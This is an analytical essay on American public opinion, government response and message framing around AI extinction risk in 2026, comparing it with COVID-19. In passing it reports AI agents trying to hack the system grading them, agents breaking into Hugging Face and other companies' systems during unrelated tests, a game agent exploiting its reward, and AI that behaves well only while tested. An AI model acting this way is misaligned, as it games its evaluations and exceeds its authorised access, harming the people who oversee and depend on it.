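Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents in September expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from 55% in March. The figure for the other repeated question rose slightly. These small changes were not simply due to people missing the news, since 69% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development. But neither repeated question was about extinction, and someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe in ten years without changing their view of AI in daily life.

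Quinnipiac asked about extinction in September, and 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording makes it easy to agree. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so could someone who has hardly thought about it. The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of serious worry. Both figures come from a single poll, so neither shows how much the posts contributed. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, although Coxon's warning was mainly about AI that improves itself.

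Wording also changes how hostile the public looks. In Pew's survey, 37% took a middle option and only 9% chose the positive answer, while 34% of Quinnipiac's respondents in March expected AI to do more good than harm. The 14-point gap between Reuters/Ipsos's 39% and Quinnipiac's 53% comes at least partly from the answers each poll offered.

One poll does point to a faster change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September. YouGov surveys people who signed up to its panel and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Roser excludes opt-in panels because people who volunteer for surveys can differ from everyone else in ways that weighting does not correct. But such a panel can still pick up a trend if the kind of volunteer stays the same, so it remains plausible that concern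 rose somewhat that September.

Fear of AI had also been growing for longer. In 2026, AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time, with its harm to politics ranked third and its harm to the economy seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that the university collected the data in the spring, so Coxon cannot have caused these rankings.

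By late September a majority wanted AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% against 54%), but the parties differed little on keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults thought was a very or extremely important task for the government. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options, 47% wanted companies to slow the development of powerful systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that more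 people preferred slowing to stopping.

### Looking for panic

Panic in the strict sense is behaviour, so opinion polls cannot show it. If the posts had caused panic, people might have emptied their bank accounts for fear that AI would wipe the records, fled the cities, or fought over supplies. There are no reports of anything like this. Journalists tend to report panic even where there is none, as the Swedish radio broadcast showed, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that the posts did not cause it.

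People's actions were much more ordinary. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. In San Francisco, people met for a picnic to talk about their anxieties about AI. Opposition to data centres grew in many towns and became an issue in the midterm elections, but it had started before September, and much of it was about noise, water and electricity.

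People did not stop using or investing in AI. Quinnipiac's March poll had found that use was increasing while opinions worsened. In AP-NORC's September poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. In November, investors bought shares in Anthropic at $83 each, after the company had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a draft of its prospectus. The price fell below $83 within days but was $98.85 on 30 November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

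A moral panic requires hostility as well as worry. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but distrusting powerful executives falls short of treating them as folk devils. Some of the harshest language came from people who rejected the alarm. Sharp called those who raise it "crazy", and President Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports.

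### Washington before and after the posts

The US government's most forceful intervention came three months before Coxon's posts, so the public alarm in September cannot explain it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government early access to their best models, and had said that it did not require licensing. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

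After the posts, Trump first played down the danger. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He said he opposed a slowdown because it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders also found that his position did not match public opinion, as 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries.

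On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". Its four layers of checks include evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision at board level, but it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators 17 days earlier, but the accord includes no means of enforcing that proposal. He told reporters the accord was "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

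A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later welcomed.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development as a whole. Amodei still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait for itself, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap illustrates the limits of voluntary restraint,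 because a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three is law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes, but Trump could veto a bill.

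### Too much or too little

People who think the response is excessive can point out that nobody died in the Hugging Face incident and that the forecasts of extinction rest on personal judgement. Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many deaths. And a slowdown in the United States might only let China take the lead, and American rules would not apply there.

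Critics of the response can point out that almost nothing in it is compulsory. The accord has no penalties, and the companies that have called for slower development are still competing to build the next model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also start only 18 months after it passed, so even if it were signed in January 2027, it would do little before July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei fears a destructive botnet.

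The case for delaying AI depends heavily on the probability of extinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a law delays AI by a year and removes one-hundredth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, Hubinger's minimum estimate, the law saves an expected 8 million lives (0.10 × 0.01 × 8 billion). If the risk is one in 10,000, it saves 8,000. But if AI would otherwise have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths that year, the delay also leads to 600,000 deaths, and the law saves more lives than it loses only if the risk of extinction is above 0.75%. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. If China took the lead and built the same systems with less care, the law might save nobody, whatever the risk.

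These numbers matter much less for measures that mainly produce information. Embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports are a small burden compared with a year's delay, and they would help show whether people like Hubinger or people like Sharp are closer to the truth. Even someone who puts the risk well below 1% has reason to want them required by law, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when the evaluators find something serious. By that standard, the response up to December 2026 was too weak. The case for a compulsory slowdown is less settled, because it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the extra time would prevent it.

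## Arguments from COVID-19 to AI

People who cite COVID-19 in arguments about AI seldom spell out their reasoning. Listing it as numbered premises makes it easier to see which ones the evidence from the pandemic supports.

### The dismissed warning

Shumer's comparison with February 2020 reached a huge audience. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) reports more than 60 million views in two days. Bregman adds a claim about track records: people who extended the curve of AI progress have been right for ten years, while people who sounded reasonable have been wrong. Together they suggest this argument:

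1. In February 2020 a few people who followed the growth curve expected a disaster, while respectable opinion was calm.
2. They were right because they followed the curve.
3. AI is now on a similar curve, and respectable opinion is calm again.
4. So the people who expect a disaster from AI are probably right too.

Some people, such as Taleb, saw the danger in January, while Sunstein was still calming readers in late February. But mainstream opinion was less calm than Shumer suggests, since the WHO had already declared an international emergency.

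The early alarmists also had to be right about how deadly the virus was, because a growth curve can show how many people a virus will soon reach but not how many of them it will kill. In 2009 WHO correctly predicted that swine flu would spread, but the disease turned out to be no more lethal than ordinary flu. The alarm of February 2020 was right because the new virus spread fast and was also much deadlier.

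Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, gives figures for the AI curve. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that an AI system can complete by itself, in terms of how long a skilled person would need for them. The answer was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in the first part of 2026. From 2022 to 2025 the length grew 720-fold in 36 months, so it doubled every

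36 ÷ log₂(720) ≈ 3.8 months

Bregman puts the current doubling time at 3 months, a little shorter than these yearly figures imply. Either way, the growth is exponential. But task length, like the number of infections, covers only half of the question, because people might still be able to control a very capable system.

Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that infections never followed an exponential curve for long. They followed a logistic curve, which has a ceiling:

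growth in infections = r × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the number infected so far, K is the most that the virus can infect and r is the early growth rate. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As N approaches K, growth stops. Coogan expects the effects of AI on society to arrive as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

This does little to discredit the alarm of early 2020, because K, the ceiling on infections, was most of humanity, and the virus did enormous damage long before infections approached it. Nobody knows K for AI. Capability could level off well below the point of danger or far above it, and the early part of the curve would look the same.

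Coogan is more persuasive about who feels the effects. Anyone could catch the virus, but AI agents change software work first, and patients still want a human surgeon to operate. This reply is about jobs, which is fair because Shumer's essay is mainly about jobs. Shumer advises readers to build up savings and practise with AI for an hour a day. Citing the essay's pandemic comparison to support warnings of extinction takes it further than Shumer did.

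The claim that people are calm has also dated, since by late September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

A more basic weakness is that the argument starts from an alarm chosen because it came true. In September 2014 the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600, partly because governments, aid workers and villagers changed their behavior. Hardly anyone now asks readers to recall that alarm. If ten alarms look alike at the start and one comes true, a person who remembers only that one will treat a 10% chance as a near certainty. Lewis's list of failed prophecies for CSIS, which includes a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the warnings that came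 true.

The pandemic alarm was also easy to check because laboratories were counting infections, whereas nobody can count progress towards extinction. After the commentator Alexander Klöpping discussed the chance of extinction on Dutch television on 10 September, a group of researchers wrote to the magazine Vrij Nederland that even a thorough search would find no basis for the 10% figure they thought he had in mind.

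*Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and argues that estimates should start from zero, because humans have never gone extinct. But that record is weak evidence about a new danger. By a common statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly probability could still be as high as about 3/*n*. That is nearly 4% a year for eighty years of nuclear weapons, and for the few years in which capable AI agents have existed, the rule excludes almost no probability. The rule also understates the possible risk here, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. The lack of data is therefore equally a reason to distrust Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and anyone who is sure that the figure is close to zero.

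Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, raises a different doubt about Bregman, who predicts a possible catastrophe within five years and then tells people to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to others. Foster finds this advice ludicrous and asks whether anyone who believed the prediction could settle for such passive measures. They could, because what one person can usefully do depends on that person's influence, not on the size of the danger. The sensible steps for a household facing COVID-19 in February 2020 were also rather dull.

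A modest version of the argument is sound. The fact that a warning sounds strange or that most people ignore it is poor evidence against it. When a danger grows exponentially, waiting until it is obvious can leave too little time to respond. These points justify looking into the warnings about AI early, but they do not show that the warnings are true.

### The repeated panic

The opposite argument treats the COVID-19 response as the mistake that people are about to repeat:

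1. Fear and deference to experts produced the COVID-19 restrictions.
2. The restrictions did more harm than good.
3. Fear and deference to experts are now driving the response to AI.
4. So people exaggerate the danger of AI, and the rules they demand will do more harm than good.

An essay in The Cannon Online makes the most detailed comparison. It sets Shumer's essay beside articles from early 2020 in which Italians warned Americans about the virus, and finds the same insider's tone and the same message that readers are next. The likeness is real, but the Italians were right. Hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed, and New York's were in serious trouble within weeks. If true and false warnings can share a style, readers can't use it to judge whether a warning is true.

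Deference to experts did not always lead to restrictions either. SAGE at first advised British ministers to hold off on them, and much of the fear originated with the public.

Gary Bauer makes a political version of the argument in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026). Bauer accepts that the virus was serious and that AI has real dangers, but argues that Democratic governors used COVID-19 as an excuse to shut down the economy before the 2020 election, and that the alarm over AI before the 2026 midterms looks like the same tactic. This fits the facts badly, because most Republican governors also ordered people to stay at home, as did many foreign governments, which were unlikely to be trying to influence an American election. Concern about AI was already high years before the midterms, and a majority of Republicans also think AI is developing too fast.

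Whether the restrictions did more harm than good depends on the measure and the period. Long school closures and long bans on care-home visits probably did, but the first limits on gatherings probably did not. The Cannon Online's claim that the controls did "nearly nothing" to stop the disease is too strong, as Australia's record in 2020 shows.

Sharp gives the best evidence that people defer too much to AI experts, and the main example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

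The warning about GPT-2 was wrong as a forecast, but it concerned misuse, so it is weak evidence about whether the same people are right to worry about losing control. It also looks premature more than mistaken. Bregman notes that later systems have won writing prizes from judges who did not know a machine had written the entries, and that machine-made "slop" now fills the web. The precaution delayed one model by nine months and was easy to undo. Under the decision rule, such a small, reversible precaution can be worth taking even when the danger is unlikely. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to doubt Amodei's sense of timing, but a much weaker reason to think that systems thousands of times more capable are harmless.

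Lind's practical objection to rushed regulation does not depend on the comparison with the pandemic. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence, each of which already has its own rules. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who points out that law enforcers can already charge companies that release dangerous products. This approach works well for a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice, but less well for agents that break into another company's systems during an unrelated test, because no sector's rules were written for them. It also cannot remedy extinction, because it punishes companies only after the harm is done.

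Even if every COVID-19 restriction had been a mistake, it would not follow that the danger of AI is exaggerated. Governments can over-react to a serious danger, as they did in some ways to COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

The argument does support caution about the powers that governments take. In an essay for the Brownstone Institute, Roger Bate writes that feedback weakens when states act to prevent a catastrophe, because officials can describe failures as necessities and use security to justify secrecy. The pandemic partly supports this, since none of the four British governments looked seriously enough at the harm lockdown would do. This is a reason to give AI laws expiry dates and independent reviews, whatever the probability of disaster.

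### Krakovna's argument about institutions

Sharp also complains that the warnings assume people will be powerless to limit the harm. The pandemic provides some evidence about whether they will be, which Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, examined in 2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*.

"Takeoff" means the change from today's AI to systems powerful enough to transform the world. Krakovna uses a definition by the researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. "Slow" is relative. Doubling in four years needs growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. People usually consider this safer than a sudden jump, although *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds the advantage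 less clear than they assume. Krakovna's reasoning runs as follows:

1. If AI advances gradually, institutions can learn from earlier cases, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.
2. They had the same opportunities with COVID-19.
3. Most of them wasted these opportunities.
4. So unless institutions improve, we should not expect gradual progress in AI to turn out well by default.

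Governments did not apply the lessons of the 2003 SARS outbreak. Many did not stock up on protective equipment or tests in February 2020, and some articles were still comparing the virus to flu in March. Krakovna fears that institutions will likewise fail to apply lessons from weaker AI systems to stronger ones, and that people will keep dismissing each new ability as "not real AI".

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the response had been poor but doubted that it would be repeated with AI. He thought the pandemic had raised many new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) would show up in weaker systems first. Most institutions had also acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI that developed over years. He added that people can choose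 not to build a dangerous AI system but cannot entirely prevent new diseases from appearing.

Krakovna replied that shortages of protective equipment were easy to foresee, and that people can prevent some pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Another participant pointed out that governments had failed at old, well-understood tasks. Shah conceded that this weakened his point about new problems, but not his other two points.

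Events since then support both Shah and Krakovna. One example they discussed was an AI system playing a boat-racing game, which earned points by circling to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race as its designers wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them, which is arguably the same fault in far more capable AI. Shah was right that weak systems would reveal the problem early, but developers had known about it for about a decade and still hadn't solved it, as Krakovna feared.

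Shah's point about time looks weaker than it did. He expected institutions to have years, but Amodei now warns of a destructive botnet within 6 to 12 months.

A different critic thought the pandemic looked more like a sudden takeoff, since the virus was unknown one month and everywhere soon after, whereas gradually advancing AI would be as visible in daily life as cars are. Krakovna agreed that the response during 2020 better matched a takeoff lasting months, but said that the poor preparation in earlier years matched a slow one. She also doubted that visibility would bring agreement. Someone whose household robot was not trying to take over the world might conclude that the worry was overblown. So far the public has become more worried as AI has spread, which supports the critic's view, but the president has called the risks a hoax. Another participant had predicted in 2020 that AI risk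 would become politicised.

The claim that most institutions wasted their opportunities also leaves out some useful exceptions. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, and South Korea had 186 cases of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. South Korea then changed its laws so it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Both countries did far better than most of Europe in 2020.

Krakovna later found more examples of failure, including Britain's delay in responding to the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". But she thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice. She had never put much weight on the comparison, and the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

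*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* looks back over the whole pandemic and takes a more hopeful view of the outcome, though not of governments. It argues that crises usually end between the best and worst cases, so people should mostly ignore those extremes, and that imperfect fixes will probably be good enough. It also predicts that misinformation will be widespread and that advanced AI, like the virus, will be impossible to get rid of once it exists.

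One reader asked what happens if humanity dies in the median case too, and described two possible worlds. In the first, the chance of extinction is 1% and the rest is divided almost evenly between fairly good and fairly bad outcomes. In the second, the chance of extinction or worse is 97%. Advice to expect the median is reassuring only in the first, and we cannot tell from the pandemic which world we live in. Imperfect fixes worked tolerably well against COVID-19 because a government that failed in March could try again in the autumn. LeCun expects AI to allow such second attempts and Yampolskiy does not, so the hopeful reading assumes without argument that LeCun is right.

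### The pandemic and AI compared

| | COVID-19 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Infections and deaths | Capability and incidents, but not the chance of extinction |
| Speed | Infections doubled every 3 to 4 days in March 2020 | Task length doubles about every 4 months |
| Reversibility | Deaths and some lost schooling were permanent, but societies recovered | Extinction would be permanent |
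| Number of actors | Billions of people and nearly 200 governments | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Who pays for restraint | Pupils, workers and isolated people | Companies and investors first, then people who would have benefited |
| Small early cases | SARS and MERS taught the countries they hit | Weak systems reveal some faults but may hide others |

Judging by these doubling times, AI is advancing about thirty times more slowly than the virus spread, but the institutions that deal with it are also slower. Governments could close schools in a day, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.8 months, it would grow about 27-fold in that time.

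Pavón argues in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the pandemic comparison fails because the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas markets, regulation and slow purchasing decisions govern how AI spreads. That is a good reason to expect offices to change gradually. It is less reassuring about loss of control, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone having bought them.

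The difference in the number of actors matters most for policy. Shumer thinks a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI, so a slowdown would not require billions of people to change how they live. When the Commerce Department acted in June, Anthropic could withdraw its two best models, which nobody could have done with a virus. But a company can't withdraw a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

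On the other hand, a single company that refuses to slow down could endanger everyone. Bregman rejects a moratorium because if data centres are stopped in California, companies will build them in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Yet by Bregman's own figures, the United States has 74% of the world's computing power and China 14%, and the most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the problem, though it would be hard to reach. Bauer argues that slowing down would hand the lead to China, as refusing to build the atomic bomb might have handed it to Germany. But American investigators had found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the American work continued, which shows that fear of a rival can persist after the evidence for it has gone.

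An AI slowdown would also harm different people than the COVID-19 restrictions did. The restrictions did the worst harm to children, whose schools closed, and to old people kept from their families. An AI slowdown would neither close schools nor separate families. Its main harm to people would be to delay benefits such as new medicines. That harm could be very large, but it can't be estimated from the record of school closures.

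We can probably learn less from small early cases about AI than about disease. A virus that infects 200 people is the same virus that could infect 200 million, but a weak AI system differs in kind from one that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A reassuring record with weak systems is therefore only limited evidence about more capable ones.

COVID-19 is better evidence of how governments behave than of how dangerous AI is, which none of these arguments can establish. Krakovna's and Bate's conclusions about governments both hold up, although they sound opposed. Governments tend to act late on a danger they could have foreseen, and once they have acted, they are slow to check whether the measures still make sense. After the swine flu affair of 1976, Neustadt and Fineberg advised deciding beforehand what evidence would change the plan, which addresses both faults. For example,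 a law could limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI as soon as outside evaluators found that a group of agents could take over large parts of the internet. The limit could lapse after a year unless legislators renewed it.

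## How wording AI risk changes what people think

Framing is the choice of which side of a subject to present. In the strict form, only the words change and the facts stay the same, as when a doctor says that 95% of patients survive an operation instead of that 5% die. The COVID-19 experiment by Dorison and colleagues, which presented the same health advice in terms of losses or gains, came close to this. Most experiments on AI use a looser form, in which one group reads about extinction and another reads about, for example, lost jobs. These groups learn different facts, so their answers may differ because of the information rather than the wording.

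A message can also succeed in one way and fail in another. Someone who reads about extinction may think it more likely, worry about it more, support stricter laws or sign a petition, and may trust the person who gave the warning either more or less. Most studies of AI messages measure only one or two of these effects.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

*Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Luccioni and LaCroix also think such alarm draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes its argument.

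*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

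The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is the same average change as if about one reader in four had moved up one point. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fits the distraction argument, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

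*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes announced the result, saying it showed that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", so she had no obvious wish to defend the warnings.

The experiments are good evidence that worrying more about extinction does not make readers worry less about bias or misinformation. They do not show whether extinction stories take newspaper space or legislative time away from these other problems. COVID-19 reduced American news coverage of the opioid crisis, and extinction stories could likewise reduce coverage of deepfakes without changing what readers think of deepfakes.

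### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event.

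The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This sounds like a rise of 20 points, but a median of such wide ranges can only move in large steps. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times, and newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change theirs:

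| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In all, 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares compare how probable that split is if 29 in 35 changes go upwards with how probable it is if each change is a coin toss:

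(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but ruling out other explanations would require a control group, such as people who answered the survey twice and heard a different talk in between. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree after listening to Soares for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who left were the least impressed, the results from the remaining 89 make the event look more persuasive than it was.

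The audience also started with an unusually high median estimate of about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be easier to persuade than others. The audience's stated estimates rose over the evening, especially among newcomers, but the study can't show how the wider public would respond or whether the change lasted a week. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, which is a little worrying after a single event built around one side's book.

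AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a much smaller effect from an informal survey in which Americans estimated the risk, read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. People rated the control argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

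In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Kestin also presented counterarguments at Harvard, but Soares was there to answer them.

### Jobs, weapons and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) compared 18 short messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about extinction did worst overall.

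Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They think extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of anything similar.

The survey did not test any of these explanations. Respondents had to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive, and the survey did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Each theme had only three messages, and one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. A compelling message also may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

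### Incidents and speakers

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script, which cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. The account made risks that had sounded like conjecture seem plausible, and it horrified many participants.

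This is the most direct comparison of an incident with a forecast, but the scripts differed in other ways. The second script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and dropped a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Focus groups are also too small to show the size of the effect in the whole population. The firm was also looking for a story that would win support for safety rules. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) similarly criticises another firm's AI survey for aiming to find the rhetoric that most helps Democrats. Engagious found that a rival, optimistic script did badly, but the industry might have written a better one.

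Search data also suggest that incidents attract more attention than forecasts. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans rarely searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. But people can draw conclusions from an incident that it does not support. These suicides, however terrible, are almost no evidence about extinction, whereas the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence about loss of control.

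Conservatives may have discounted the three executives because they had something to sell. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), a former technology executive describes such warnings as part fundraising and part ego, while a consultant says some reflect genuine concern. Independent experts may not be much more persuasive. Of the arguments that AI Impacts tested, the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, a study led by Dror Walter, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Someone with that view might believe a warning about AI but not trust the people giving it to fix the problem.

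None of these studies randomly assigned the same warning to different speakers, so they cannot show whether a company head, an independent scientist or a government official would be the most persuasive. The speaker's political party may matter more in future. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet", but the president has since called the risks of AI a hoax.

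Wording may have the least effect on support for regulation, because that support is already high. Participants in the first round of focus groups backed six specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, includes a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which mandatory safety standards beat every alternative offered. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince the public that extinction is likely. But people who want regulation because of jobs or children may be satisfied with laws about jobs or children, which would do little to slow the development of superintelligence.

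### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories wanted the world to make preventing extinction by AI a priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

In an American survey, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a second survey, which asked people to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

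Many of them objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Several described pandemics as a much more serious danger than AI, so they seem to have rejected the comparison because they took pandemics seriously, not because they thought the alarm over COVID-19 had been exaggerated. Some might have supported action on AI if the statement had left the comparison out. To find out, Rethink Priorities would have had to show a random half of the sample a version without it, which it did not do.

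Agreement may depend more on who is reading than on the comparison. Kestin and Soares cite two other surveys that used the same sentence. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk.

### Whether to state the odds

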